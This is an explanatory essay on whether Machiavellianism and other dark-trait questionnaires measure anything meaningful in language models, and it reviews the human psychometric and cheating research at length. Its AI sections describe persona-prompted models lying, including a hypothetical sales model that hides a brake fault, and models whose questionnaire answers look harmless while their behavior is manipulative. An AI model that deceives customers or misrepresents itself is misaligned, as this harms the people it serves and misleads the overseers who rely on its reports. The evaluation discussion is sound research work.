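# Whether human dark personality traits carry over to the behavior of language models

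## What it would mean for a human trait to carry over to a language model

Dark personality traits are lasting tendencies to seek one's own advantage at other people's expense. Psychologists measure them with questionnaires that score how far a person agrees with a series of statements. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They also instruct models to act as people with dark traits and record how the models lie, bargain or cooperate. People with high scores tend to cheat somewhat more and act somewhat more selfishly. But a language model can take on a new character with each new instruction, so researchers need separate evidence to tell whether its score means anything similar.

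### Machiavellianism, the dark triad and the Dark Factor

Machiavellianism is a personality trait that combines manipulativeness, cynicism about people and indifference to morality in pursuit of self-interest. The psychologist Richard Christie began to study it in 1955, after noticing that researchers had written a great deal about the followers of political and religious movements but very little about the leaders. He and Florence Geis wrote statements that Niccolò Machiavelli might have made, and tested whether people who agreed with them also behaved more manipulatively. Their 20-item questionnaire, the Mach-IV, appeared in 1970. It is still the most widely used measure of the trait, although psychologists dispute how many dimensions it has. The trait is not a mental illness, and Christie expected a good manipulator to be free of serious psychological disturbance.

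In 2002 Delroy Paulhus and Kevin Williams grouped Machiavellianism with narcissism (grandiosity and a hunger for admiration) and psychopathy (callousness with poor impulse control), and called the group the dark triad. They were describing traits in the general population, below the clinical threshold. The Short Dark Triad (SD3), a 27-item questionnaire, has nine items for each trait. The traits overlap a good deal. Among 489 adults who took part in the SD3's development, Machiavellianism scores correlated at .50 with psychopathy and at .18 with narcissism. In theory, Machiavellians plan ahead, build alliances and protect their reputations, while psychopaths take whatever is immediately available. Critics doubt that the questionnaires detect this difference.

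Other psychologists measure the overlap between the dark traits. *Measuring the Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Zettler and Hilbig, 2019) describes a Dark Factor, or D, as the tendency to pursue one's own gain while ignoring, accepting or deliberately causing harm to others, together with beliefs that justify doing so. The gain may be money, status or a feeling of superiority. A typical justifying belief is that other people are stupid and deserve what they get. D underlies the dark traits roughly as general intelligence underlies particular mental abilities, and each trait adds its own features. A psychopath may hardly notice the harm, a Machiavellian notices but does not care, and a sadist enjoys it. *Using a serious game for a brief assessment of dark personality* (2026) summarizes a rival view, that low agreeableness or low scores on a trait called Honesty-Humility may explain the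 common core better than a new factor does. Agreeableness is one of the Big Five, the standard model of broad personality traits, along with openness, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism.

### How psychologists get from answers to a trait

Psychologists can't observe a trait directly, so they infer it from self-report, in which people say how much they agree with short statements about themselves, called items. To build their questionnaire for D, for example, Moshagen and colleagues tried more than 180 items from existing measures on almost 159,000 volunteers and kept 70. They worded half of the 70 in reverse, so that agreement lowers the score. Without reversed items, a person who agrees with everything would get a high score.

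Reliability is the consistency of the scores. One common index, Cronbach's alpha, rises toward 1 when people who endorse one item also tend to endorse the others; for the 70 items it was .97. As another check, 77 people repeated the questionnaire after about five weeks, and their two sets of scores correlated at .95. Both figures are very high, but a questionnaire can give consistent scores and still measure the wrong thing.

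Researchers use factor analysis to find the few underlying dimensions that would explain which answers go together. The number and content of those dimensions are the questionnaire's factor structure. In a late pool of 118 items, one strong factor accounted for 30 percent of the variation in answers, and eleven weak ones accounted for 1 to 3 percent each. That pattern fits a single common core plus a little variation specific to particular traits.

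Comparing two groups requires measurement invariance, which means that the questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in both. If Danish and Thai readers understand an item differently, their scores could differ even if their levels of the trait do not. Moshagen and colleagues favored items that worked similarly across countries, ages and sexes, but they did not formally test for invariance. Since invariance requires this much care even among people, researchers should not assume that it holds between people and language models.

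Finally, predictive validity is how well a score predicts separately measured behavior. Moshagen and colleagues let participants skip a tedious letter-counting task if they reported that two coin tosses, which the researchers could not see, had both come up heads. After correcting for the one in four honest participants who would get two heads by chance, they found that D scores correlated at .34 with cheating. D also correlated at −.43 with generosity in dividing real money with a stranger, and at .22 with participants giving up their own money to leave the stranger with less.

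### What a correlation is worth

A correlation, written r, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research* (Funder and Ozer, 2019) recommends a simple conversion. If half of a group scores high on a trait and half of the group cheats, someone who guesses that the high scorers are the cheats will be right about 50 + 50r times in 100.

| r | Correct guesses per 100 | A familiar relation of similar size |
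|---|---|---|
| .10 | 55 | Antihistamines and relief from sneezing (.11) |
| .20 | 60 | The average published finding in social and personality psychology (about .2) |
| .40 | 70 | Height and weight among American adults (.44) |

Random guessing would score 50. By this standard the figures for D are strong, but Funder and Ozer warn that correlations of .40 or more in psychology are often overestimates. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual ceiling for predicting a specific behavior from a broad human trait lower, at about .20. Asking people whether they intend to do that particular thing predicts it better, at about .47.

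Small correlations can still matter over many occasions. In baseball, batting skill correlates at only .056 with the result of a single turn at bat, yet over a season of about 550 turns it separates good teams from bad ones. A slight but steady tendency to deceive could likewise matter in a model that handles millions of conversations. But a correlation of .20 is not much help in predicting what a model will do in one negotiation, because 40 guesses in 100 would be wrong.

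### Models, persona prompts and agents

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how likely each possible next token is, a token being a word or part of a word. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, write this as

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t}; \theta)$$

Here $x_t$ is the next token, $x_{<t}$ is all the text so far, and $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The choice is usually partly random, so the same question can get different answers. When a researcher enters the item "Most people are basically good and kind" and asks for a number from 1 to 5, the model's self-report is the token that comes next.

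A persona prompt is an instruction to answer or act as a character with stated traits. It changes the preceding text $x_{<t}$ but not the model's parameters $\theta$. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a small set of examples, does change $\theta$. The persona text can be present both when the model fills in a questionnaire and when it plays a game, so it can shift the answers and the behavior together, even if the answers would not otherwise help predict the behavior.

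Persona prompts also make it less clear what is being tested. Ye and colleagues distinguish studies that test a model in its default state, as one individual, from studies that run one model under many personas and treat the results as a population. The first kind measures what the model is like without an assigned character, while the second measures how well it can play characters. There is some evidence that the values a model expresses by default and those it expresses on instruction depend on partly different internal components, so a result about one may not hold for the other.

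In an agentic setting, a model takes many actions in sequence, often with tools or other agents, and its earlier actions affect the situations it faces later. It might run a simulated shop for a month, or negotiate with a supplier it will need again. Memory, tools and the other parties all influence what it does. Ye and colleagues found that systematic ways to measure traits under these conditions were still largely missing.

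### Four things that "transfer" can mean

A statement that Machiavellianism "transfers" to language models could be any of these claims:

1. Models give coherent answers to the questionnaire.
2. Their answers have the structure found in people.
3. Inducing the trait changes how a model behaves.
4. The score predicts behavior beyond what the instruction already tells us.

Coherent answers are the easiest to obtain. Ye and colleagues report that models often reach an alpha (a measure of internal consistency) above .8 on multiple-choice personality tests. The same models may give different answers when someone rewords an item or reorders the options, and some agree with both a statement and its reverse. Even excellent consistency is weak evidence about behavior. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) introduces a questionnaire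 about habits typical of chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests, and reports five factors, each with an alpha of at least .93. In the same study, 151 people rated samples of the models' writing. On average, the models' self-reports correlated with those ratings at .09, and the margin of error included zero.

Human structure is a more demanding condition, and models often fail it in the studies that Ye and colleagues review. If answers to the items of a Machiavellianism scale do not correlate in models as they do in people, it is unclear what the total score measures. A match would not prove much either, because models learn from enormous amounts of human writing and could plausibly reproduce the way people's opinions cluster without acting on any of them.

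A researcher can test whether an induced trait changes behavior without a questionnaire, by giving one copy of a model a ruthless persona and another a neutral prompt, then counting how often each one lies. A clear difference shows that the persona has a causal effect, which matters to anyone who lets customers write their own personas. However, that effect may only be the model following instructions.

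A questionnaire score adds to a prediction only if it helps forecast the model's behavior when the prompt is already known. Suppose a car dealer tells a sales model to be a shrewd operator who will say anything to close a deal. The model hides a brake fault in 80 sales out of 100, compared with 5 out of 100 when it is told to be frank, and it scores far higher on the SD3 under the shrewd prompt. The induced trait has changed the model's behavior, and the score looks like a good predictor. The dealer then writes twenty versions of the shrewd prompt. Their SD3 scores vary widely, but the high-scoring versions hide the fault no more often than the low-scoring ones. Within that set, the score doesn't improve on the forecast the dealer could make by reading the prompt.

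A model that plays a manipulator convincingly could even score low on a questionnaire that measures manipulativeness, because it might give the harmless answers a manipulator would give at a job interview.

Experiments by Kocielnik and colleagues give some reason to take the dealer's problem seriously, though they concern risk-taking, flattery, honesty and bias rather than dark traits. Across 11 models, persona prompts generally made self-reports more consistent across conversations but did not make the models' behavior match them. *The Personality Illusion* (2025), an earlier study using Big Five and self-control questionnaires, also found coherent profiles that did not predict the models' behavior.

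### A cheap test and an expensive one

Questionnaires are appealing because they are quick and easy to run. Millisecond's *Short Dark Triad Personality Test (SD3)*, a computer version for human subjects, takes three minutes, and a model can answer the 27 items faster than that. A serious agentic test needs a simulated environment, long runs, many repetitions and some way to judge what happened. If a dark-trait score were valid, a developer could screen every new model and every customer-written persona before giving it access to other people's money.

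An invalid score would be worse than no score, because people would act on it. In the study by Contreras, Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, while human raters found it far more guarded than average. That mistake is fairly harmless. With dark traits, the serious mistake is a low score for a model that will cheat when cheating is rewarded. A developer who rewrites a persona prompt and sees the model's Machiavellianism score drop may conclude that the product has become safer, when only the model's answers to the questionnaire have changed.

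## The Mach-IV questionnaire and the search for its factors

Researchers who report that a language model scores high on Machiavellianism are using a measure designed for people, and psychologists have argued for decades about what it measures in people. Most of the argument concerns the Mach-IV, a 20-item questionnaire. Critics say its items do not form a stable pattern, so the total score mixes several things in unknown proportions. They also say high scorers resemble impulsive rule-breakers more than patient schemers.

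### From Machiavelli to 20 statements

Christie began with a sketch of a successful manipulator: someone with little emotional involvement in other people, little concern for conventional morality and little commitment to any ideology. He looked for this outlook in the ancient political writers Kautilya, from India, and Shang Yang, from China, before he settled on Machiavelli. A few of the items stay close to their source. In *The Prince*, Machiavelli remarks that men forget the death of a father sooner than the loss of their inheritance, and the Mach-IV has nearly the same sentence, with "property" in place of the inheritance. Other items only share his tone:

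- "It is wise to flatter important people."
- "It is hard to get ahead without cutting corners here and there."
- "Most men are brave."

Agreeing with the items on flattery or cutting corners raises the score, while agreeing that most men are brave lowers it, because a Machiavellian thinks poorly of people. Ten of the 20 items are reverse-scored in this way. The original grouping has nine items on deceitful tactics, nine on a cynical view of human nature, and two on morality.

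People answer each item with a number $a_i$ from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The scorer subtracts the answers to reversed items from 8, adds everything up, and then adds a constant of 20:

$$\text{score} = 20 + \sum_{\text{direct}} a_i + \sum_{\text{reversed}} (8 - a_i)$$

Scores range from 20 × 1 + 20 = 40 to 20 × 7 + 20 = 160. Someone who answers 4 to every item gets 20 × 4 + 20 = 100, so the constant 20 just puts the neutral point at a round number. Someone who strongly agrees with all 20 items also gets 100, because reverse scoring leaves ten 7s and ten 1s. Some language models agree with both a statement and its reverse, and they would also score near 100, as if they held moderate views.

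Some researchers don't add the constant of 20. Al Aïn, Carré and colleagues (2013), in *What is the emotional core of the multidimensional Machiavellian personality trait?*, gave a French version to 107 people and scored it from 20 to 140. Their average of 71.59 would be 91.59 on the 40-to-160 scale, so anyone comparing a model's score with published human averages has to check which scale the researchers used.

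### Three factors, six factors, nine factors

If the 20 items measure a few distinct things, a factor analysis should find roughly the same groups of items in every sample. The analysis gives each item a loading on each factor, which measures how closely the item follows that factor. Researchers commonly ignore loadings below .30. Miller, Nicols and Konopaske (2019), in *Measurement invariance tests of revisions to archaically worded items in the Mach IV scale*, collected eight earlier analyses, which found between three and nine factors. They use the flattery item (item 9 in their numbering) to show how much the groups change between analyses.

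| Analysis | Factor with item 9 | Other items on that factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1970, the original | 3 | 19 |
| 1975 | 1 | 6, 7, 10 |
| 1977, Chinese sample | 4 | 1 |
| 1977, American sample | 2 | 1, 5, 7, 10, 20 |
| 1981 | 1 | 1, 3, 4, 7 |
| 1987 | 2 | 1, 3, 6, 7, 16, 18, 19 |
| 1989 | 5 | 16 |
| 2004 | 1 | 13, 14, 17, 20 |

The factor numbers are only labels, so a move from factor 3 to factor 1 means little by itself. It matters more that the items grouped with item 9 change from one analysis to another. No other item shares a factor with item 9 in more than four of the eight analyses.

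The Mach-IV usually lists the flattery statement as item 15 and a statement about being humble and honest as item 9. Some of the earlier analysts probably used that order, in which case the table follows a different statement. But item 15's placement varies just as much. It appears on factors 1, 2, 2, 5, both 3 and 4, 1, and 7 in the other analyses, and on no factor in the 2004 analysis.

Some of this variation arises because analysts used different statistical methods and had to judge how many factors to keep. Miller and colleagues suspected that the wording also contributed. Few students today know that P. T. Barnum was a showman, and a statement about "most men" may read differently to women. Miller and colleagues tested the effect of the wording in two studies at one American university.

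In the first study, 295 students answered the original items. Their answers yielded six factors, which together explained about half of the variation. Two items belonged to no factor and two belonged to more than one. Alpha was .68, which is modest for a scale of 20 items.

In the second study, 243 students got the original questionnaire and 240 got a version with eight items rewritten in modern English, such as "Most people are brave" instead of "Most men are brave". The researchers tried to fit the six factors from the first study to the new answers, but the calculation failed until they had dropped three items, one at a time. This left 17 items on four factors. The original wording scored .914 and the modern wording .856 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit and .90 is a lenient minimum. Both scores are inflated, because dropping troublesome items makes any model fit better.

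Old-fashioned language was not the main problem, since the two versions had the same pattern of factors and equally strong loadings, although the amount of random error differed for three of the rewritten items. But the new wording did change how people answered. When "men won't work hard unless they're forced to do so" became a statement about people, average agreement rose by .58 of a standard deviation, and answers to the Barnum item shifted by .73. A researcher who modernizes the items before giving them to a language model therefore can't compare the model's score directly with older human scores.

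Miller and colleagues concluded that the scale's problems "might be insurmountable". They urged psychologists to develop other measures and to record actual Machiavellian behavior from several sources. Their participants were all students, so the factors they found may not hold in the general population. Almost every new sample seems to produce different factors, which is part of the difficulty with the scale.

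### What an unstable structure does to the total

Suppose that Anna expects the worst of people but doesn't deceive them. After reversal, she scores 6 on each of the nine items about human nature, 2 on each of the nine about tactics, and 4 on each of the two about morality. Ben thinks well of people but lies to them, and he scores 2 on each human nature item, 6 on each tactics item and 4 on each morality item. With the scale's constant of 20 added, both get 54 + 18 + 8 + 20 = 100, the same total as someone who answers every item neutrally, although a business partner would have more reason to worry about Ben.

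If psychologists agreed on how to group the items, they could score views and tactics separately and tell Anna from Ben. But a grouping that works in one sample may fail in the next, so they can't be sure which items belong in which score. The smaller groups also tend to be unreliable. In the French study by Al Aïn and colleagues, alpha was .69 for the whole questionnaire but only .51 for the tactics items and .41 for the items about human nature.

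A survey of 1,011 adults by Bonfá-Araujo, Blötner and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation and Instability*, points to another problem. They split the Mach-IV into four parts: deceitful tactics, honest tactics, a cynical view of people and a positive view of people. If honesty and deceit were opposite ends of one dimension, scores for honest and deceitful tactics would have a strong negative correlation, but the correlation was only −.11. For cynical and positive views it was −.06. Deceitful tactics and cynical views, which are distinct in theory, correlated at .59.

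The items grouped at least partly by the direction of their wording. A general habit of agreeing would produce this pattern, because people with that habit endorse honest and deceitful statements alike. Reversed items keep the habit from inflating the total score, but it can still distort the factors.

### The overlap with psychopathy

Even if the Mach-IV had a stable factor structure, it might not measure Machiavellianism as theory describes it. In theory, Machiavellians are planners with good self-control, but none of the 20 items covers planning ahead or resisting impulses.

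Miller, Hyatt and colleagues (2016), a different team from the one that modernized the items, tested in *Psychopathy and Machiavellianism* whether Machiavellianism scales can distinguish a Machiavellian from a psychopath. In a sample of 393 online participants, a model that merged the two traits fitted the answers as well as one that separated them. The team also examined how each trait related to personality ratings from the participants and people who knew them, reported childhood adversity, and psychological symptoms, using that sample and 341 students. The two traits had nearly identical profiles, and both were associated with poor self-restraint.

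Finally, the researchers asked 36 experts to describe a typical Machiavellian using the traits of the Big Five model. People who scored high on the scales were too impulsive to match the description. The equal fit of the two models proves little by itself, since it only means that the data did not favor either one. The mismatch with the experts' description is a more serious problem, because it suggests that the questionnaires miss the feature that distinguishes a Machiavellian in theory.

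A meta-analysis by Vize and colleagues (2018) reached a similar conclusion from a much larger body of research. Psychopathy and Machiavellianism had largely the same correlates, while narcissism had different ones, and the choice of questionnaire made little difference. Vize and colleagues suggested treating existing work on Machiavellianism as "a secondary psychopathy literature".

Estimates of the overlap vary widely. Knitter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the dark triad*, cite an average correlation of .58 between the two scores, so the scores share about a third of their variation (.58 squared). They also cite an analysis of several questionnaires in which the underlying factors shared nearly 80 percent of their variation. Part of the gap arises because raw scores contain random error, which weakens correlations and which factor models are meant to remove. In their own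 analysis of the SD3, which combined 11 North American studies, items about revenge contributed to the overlap.

Some researchers defend the trait. Knitter and colleagues also cite studies in which Machiavellianism and psychopathy relate differently to cheating and impulsivity, though the differences seem to depend on the questionnaires. Walczak, Rogoza and Jones (2026) provide stronger support in *The (in)distinguishability of Machiavellianism and psychopathy*. They asked 317 Polish adults every evening for 30 days what they had done that day, rather than measuring them once. One Machiavellian item was "I kept a low profile to get my way", and one psychopathic item was "I lost control of myself".

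*Psychopathy and Machiavellianism often look identical, but daily behavior suggests otherwise* (Petrova, 2026) reports that psychopathy and Machiavellianism still overlapped by more than 70 percent when researchers averaged each person's results over a month. The overlap fell to about 16 percent when they looked at how the same person varied from day to day, so a person could scheme on a given day without being reckless. Scheming on one day also predicted more reckless behavior on the next, but recklessness did not predict later scheming. One possible explanation is that Machiavellians hold back while they might get caught and act recklessly once they feel safe.

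These results support the concept more than they support the questionnaires. Most of the participants were young, educated women, and the daily items were chosen to describe quite different acts. More importantly, an ordinary questionnaire gives one score per person, and at that level the study found the usual overlap between the traits. A language model that fills in the SD3 once per prompt gets the same kind of score, and in some models the dark traits correlate almost perfectly.

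### Repairs and replacements

Some psychologists have given up on separating the traits and measure what they share, as Moshagen and colleagues do with D. Others have tried to keep Machiavellianism as a separate trait by changing the questionnaire.

Monaghan's thesis, *Two-Dimensional Machiavellianism*, found that ten of the 20 Mach-IV items form two reliable groups, cynical views and immoral tactics. To check that this was not another sample-specific result, Monaghan, Bizumic and Sellbom obtained 15 datasets covering 17,004 people aged 11 to 85. Their paper, *Nomological network of two-dimensional Machiavellianism*, found the same two factors across cultures, languages, ages and sexes. This is far better evidence of a stable structure than there is for any solution using all 20 items. However, the shortened questionnaire kept some confusing wording and did not deal properly with some people's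 habit of agreeing with statements regardless of content.

In *Two-Dimensional Machiavellianism*, Monaghan, Bizumic and colleagues (2020) wrote the 12-item Two-Dimensional Machiavellianism Scale and tested it on six samples totaling 3,886 people. Its two factors were consistent across the samples, between men and women, and over three months in 338 people who took it twice.

The two scores also correlated with different traits, so adding them together loses information. People with cynical views tended to be less happy and less emotionally stable. Those who endorsed immoral tactics were less willing to return favors and more inclined to let the ends justify the means in moral dilemmas. The tactics score is therefore the natural choice for studying whether someone will exploit a partner. But it also correlated with psychopathy and low conscientiousness, so the new scale solves the problem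 of structure but does not capture the disciplined schemer that the theory describes.

The Machiavellian Personality Scale, published by Jason Dahling, Brian Whitaker and Paul Levy in 2009, has 16 items in four parts: amoral manipulation, desire for control, desire for status and distrust of others. It covers motives that the Mach-IV leaves out, and its parts are reasonably internally consistent. *Entrepreneurial Intentions of Teams* used the scale with students on a course and reported alphas from .75 to .84. *Machiavellian Ways to Academic Cheating* reported alphas from .70 to .80 in an Italian sample, but dropped two of the five manipulation items because they loaded too weakly.

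One item on the scale reads "I would cheat if there was a low chance of getting caught". A correlation between that answer and actual cheating would help predict cheating, but it would be weak evidence of a broad trait, because respondents are forecasting the same behavior that is then measured.

The Five Factor Machiavellianism Inventory responds most directly to the complaint about psychopathy. Its developers asked experts to describe a Machiavellian on 30 narrow personality traits and kept the 13 that stood out, including several related to order, competence and deliberation. They wrote 201 questions and cut them to 52 after testing them on 710 people. The 13 traits form three factors: antagonism (selfishness, callousness and manipulation), agency (confidence and drive) and planfulness (careful forethought). The developers include Joshua Miller, Donald Lynam and Colin Vize, who had also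 led the criticism of the older scales, so results from other teams are especially useful.

In the survey by Bonfá-Araujo and colleagues, 1,011 adults answered the new inventory, the Mach-IV, and a Big Five questionnaire.

| | Mach-IV deceitful tactics | Mach-IV cynical views | Agreeableness | Conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antagonism | .58 | .52 | −.67 | −.29 |
| Agency | −.13 | −.12 | .31 | .60 |
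| Planfulness | −.14 | −.18 | .26 | .58 |
| Inventory total | .19 | .15 | −.07 | .47 |

The new inventory's antagonism score agrees fairly well with the darker parts of the Mach-IV, but its total score hardly does, even though both questionnaires are named for the same trait. The total correlated at .81 with agency and .47 with antagonism, so confident and energetic people tend to score high whether or not they exploit anyone. A well-organized manager who treats people kindly could score higher than a lazy swindler. The inventory includes planning, as the theory requires, but its total still has the old problem of adding up traits that don't belong together.

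A deeper difficulty is that antagonism and planfulness did not usually go together in this sample. They correlated at −.24, so people high in one tended to be slightly low in the other. The survey also sorted respondents into two groups by their overall pattern of answers. The more deliberate and self-confident group scored about .6 of a standard deviation lower on manipulativeness than the more emotionally unstable group. Cool, patient manipulators may well exist all the same, since all the measures were self-reports and such people have good reason not to admit to manipulating others.

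Researchers who want a quick measure tend to use short dark-triad questionnaires instead, either the SD3 or the even shorter Dirty Dozen, which has four items for each trait. The SD3's successor, the Short Dark Tetrad, adds sadism and has new Machiavellianism items meant to reduce the overlap with psychopathy. Knitter and colleagues report that Machiavellianism and psychopathy share only 18 to 24 percent of their variance in the new version. However, psychopathy and sadism share 38 to 45 percent, so some of the overlap has shifted to that pair.

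Internal consistency is a poor guide to which scale is best. The figures below are alphas or values of the closely related index omega.

| Scale | Items | Internal consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Mach-IV, total | 20 | .68 to .70 |
| Mach-IV, four parts | 20 in all | .46 to .71 |
| Machiavellian Personality Scale, four parts | 16 in all | .70 to .84 |
| Five Factor Machiavellianism Inventory, three factors | 52 in all | .67 to .80 |
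| SD3, Machiavellianism | 9 | .71 to .76 |
| Dirty Dozen, Machiavellianism | 4 | .81 to .87 |

The shortest scale has the highest figures, even though these indexes normally favor longer scales, probably because its four items are almost the same question in different words. When Peter Jonason and Gregory Webster introduced the Dirty Dozen in 2010, its four-item Machiavellianism score correlated at only .34 with the Mach-IV. By the conversion that Funder and Ozer recommend, guessing from one scale whether a person was in the upper half on the other would be right about 67 times in 100. Correcting for random error, with consistencies of about .70 and .80, raises the correlation only to about .45. The same four items had a higher uncorrected correlation, .44, with an established psychopathy questionnaire than with the Mach-IV.

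## Lying and cheating by people who score high on Machiavellianism

People who score high on Machiavellianism cheat somewhat more than others when money is on offer and the risk is low. Most of this link seems to come from what Machiavellianism shares with the other dark traits. Researchers have not shown that high scorers lie more skillfully. A questionnaire with a muddled structure would still be useful if high scorers reliably lied and cheated more than others. These results are also a natural basis for interpreting a language model's score.

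### Lying under questioning

*Studies in Machiavellianism* (Christie and Geis, 1970) includes an experiment by Ralph Exline and colleagues on eye contact and cheating. The researchers led participants to cheat and then questioned them about it. According to *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive* (Wright, Berry and colleagues, 2015), high scorers lied more convincingly than low scorers, but five further studies did not show the same pattern.

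The experimenters set up the cheating, so they could test how well people cover up a misdeed but not who would choose to commit one. Someone who stays calm under questioning might never cheat without encouragement. Later researchers offered people money to lie and let them decide whether to do it.

### Coin flips and false records

In *Duplicity Among the Dark Triad*, Jones and Paulhus (2017) tested paid online workers, most of whom filled in the SD3. In one task, participants called heads or tails and flipped a virtual coin for a bonus. The instructions told them that a software glitch allowed extra flips and asked them to flip only once. In fact, the program made everyone lose the first two flips and win the third. Flipping more than once counted as cheating, and the program recorded it.

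In a second study, some participants also read that the researchers would check for extra flips and reject the work of anyone who had made them, which can make it harder for a worker to get other jobs. In another study, cheating required a more deliberate lie. Participants guessed five times which of three doors was the winner, and later reported their number of wins on a separate page. Everyone had won exactly once, so any higher number was false.

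| Task | Share who cheated | Correlation with Machiavellianism | Correlation with psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip, 292 people | 13% | .18 | .23 |
| Coin flip without a warning, part of a group of 441 | 17% | .21 | .17 |
| Coin flip with a warning, the rest of that group | 10% | .05 | .15 |
| False report of wins, 254 people | 8% | .24 | .24 |

The drop from .21 to .05 fits the theory that Machiavellians weigh the risk to their reputation while psychopaths do not. But the evidence is fragile, because only about 20 people cheated after the warning and the test for a change in Machiavellianism's effect barely reached the usual threshold (p = .045). In another study of 501 people, Machiavellianism was more strongly related to cheating after a tiring mental task, which may mean that high scorers need effort to keep from cheating. Other psychologists doubt that such tasks reliably weaken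 self-control.

Correlations of this size would not help much in identifying individual cheats. In the study with the doors, 21 of the 254 participants lied, so guessing that nobody lied would be correct for about 92% of participants without using any scores.

Studies of students have also linked Machiavellianism to cheating at university, but Palomaki (2016) notes in *Machiavelli as a poker mate* that the link is weaker than for psychopathy. Jones and Paulhus mention that high scorers prefer hidden plagiarism to copying during an exam.

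### What honesty-humility leaves over

The largest body of evidence concerns a different trait, honesty-humility, which combines sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. It is one of six traits in the HEXACO model, an alternative to the Big Five. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018) reanalyzed the raw data from 16 studies in *Who lies?*, with 5,002 responses from 4,855 people. In most of the studies, participants tossed a coin or rolled a die in private, then reported whether they had won a small prize, often €5.

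The researchers could not see the outcome, but they knew the chance of winning, $p$. If $d$ is the probability that someone would claim a win whatever happened, then

$$P(\text{claims a win}) = d + (1-d)\,p$$

Heck and colleagues estimated $d$ at 26 percent on average, meaning that about 26 people in 100 will claim the prize whether or not they win. If the chance of winning is one in four, about 18 or 19 of the other 74 will win and truthfully claim it. The researchers therefore expect about 45 claims per 100 people, compared with 25 if everyone were honest.

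They then estimated how the odds of dishonesty changed when a trait score rose by one standard deviation. An odds ratio of 1 means no change, and a ratio of .50 means the odds halve.

| Trait | Odds ratio, HEXACO | Odds ratio, Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty-humility | .53 | no such trait |
| Agreeableness | .91 | .75 |
| Conscientiousness | .86 | .85 |
| Openness | .93 | .80 |
| Extraversion | 1.10 | 1.11 |
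| Emotionality | 1.02 | no such trait |
| Neuroticism | no such trait | 1.18 |

Only honesty-humility and Big Five agreeableness had clear effects, and the effect of agreeableness disappeared after controlling for honesty-humility. The estimated probability of dishonesty was 15 percent for people one standard deviation above the average in honesty-humility and 38 percent for those one standard deviation below it, so even the low scorers were more likely to be honest than not on any one occasion.

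Heck and colleagues did not measure Machiavellianism, so their data can't directly show how well it predicts dishonesty once honesty-humility is held constant. The closest evidence is from *Filling in the missing pieces*, in which Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2024) gave 1,916 people two paid tests of dishonesty about five weeks apart and measured the three dark triad traits and sadism. All four traits predicted dishonesty, but almost entirely through D, the tendency that dark traits share. Only narcissism predicted dishonesty beyond D, and only slightly, which Hilbig and colleagues suggest may be due to its competitive side.

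The Dark Factor of Personality (D) overlaps strongly with low honesty-humility, so controlling for honesty-humility would probably leave little of Machiavellianism's effect as well. But *Theoretical and empirical dissociations between the Dark Factor of Personality and Honesty-Humility* reports that D, unlike low honesty-humility, also covers distrustful beliefs, which are central to Machiavellian cynicism.

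The findings offer little support for the idea that dishonest people are disciplined schemers. Hilbig and colleagues found that neither self-control nor impulsivity was related to dishonesty. Heck and colleagues found evidence against the theory that people low in honesty-humility hold back from lying if they are orderly or fearful. Honesty-humility was also no weaker a predictor of dishonesty when a win was unlikely and a false claim would therefore look more suspicious. But these tasks may give a schemer nothing to plan for, since nobody can prove that any particular person lied. Jones and Paulhus's small study is a better test of caution because it used a real threat of punishment.

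### Are high scorers better liars?

A person can be willing to manipulate others without being good at it. Wright and colleagues tested skill directly in 75 adults, who sat in groups of five. Participants took turns speaking for 20 to 30 seconds about topics such as animal testing, and a tablet told each speaker whether to lie or tell the truth about their opinion. The other four judged whether the speaker was lying. The best liars and the best judges could win £50.

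Listeners correctly judged whether a speaker was lying 51.5 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. Mach-IV scores correlated at −.10 with how easily listeners could tell a speaker's lies from the truth and at −.03 with the ability to spot other people's lies, neither distinguishable from zero. With only 75 participants, the study could have missed a small advantage in lying, but a large one is unlikely.

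Earlier experiments gave conflicting results. In one, listeners caught high scorers' lies less often, but a later team could not repeat the result. In another, high scorers lied better than low scorers but were no better at detecting lies. Wright and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of this literature that found no evidence that high scorers are more skilled.

People who believed that lying is acceptable were harder to catch lying, perhaps because they had practiced more. They also tended to score higher on the Mach-IV (r = .38), but Mach-IV scores did not predict successful lying, probably because the scale combines views about lying with views about many other things.

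High scorers are not noticeably more intelligent either. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad*, a meta-analysis, combined 15 results for Machiavellianism from 1,901 people and found an average correlation of .02, with a 95 percent interval from −.02 to .07. This weakens the popular idea of a brilliant manipulator, though high scorers could still have a special talent for handling people, since there is almost no research on dark traits and social intelligence. The same meta-analysis notes a lack of convincing evidence that people who score high on existing Machiavellianism tests plan their behavior carefully.

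### Machiavellian managers

Manipulation has more time to benefit the manipulator in a workplace than in a coin flip, and other people can see it. *Massive psychology study reveals disturbing truths about Machiavellian leaders* (Dolan, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Alexander Marbut, P. D. Harms and M. Credé that combined 163 samples totaling 510,925 participants.

Employees of Machiavellian leaders reported more abuse, more burnout and less job satisfaction. Machiavellianism accounted for nearly half of the variation in how people rated the relationship between leader and employee, and more than a quarter of the variation in abusive supervision. These figures correspond to correlations with absolute values of about .7 and at least .5, far larger than any in the cheating experiments.

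People who scored high on Machiavellianism were about as likely as anyone else to hold leadership positions, and their bosses and coworkers were about as likely to consider them effective. Employees may see conduct that their managers' bosses never witness. But the meta-analysis relied heavily on subjective ratings, and an employee who resents a manager may call that manager both manipulative and abusive. Where the same employee supplied both ratings, the correlation partly measures the employee's general opinion of the manager.

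Leaders who scored high also tended to describe themselves as unethical and inconsiderate, and Marbut says they openly admit to such tactics. This eases the worry that manipulators will hide their nature from researchers, but only for those the questionnaires detect.

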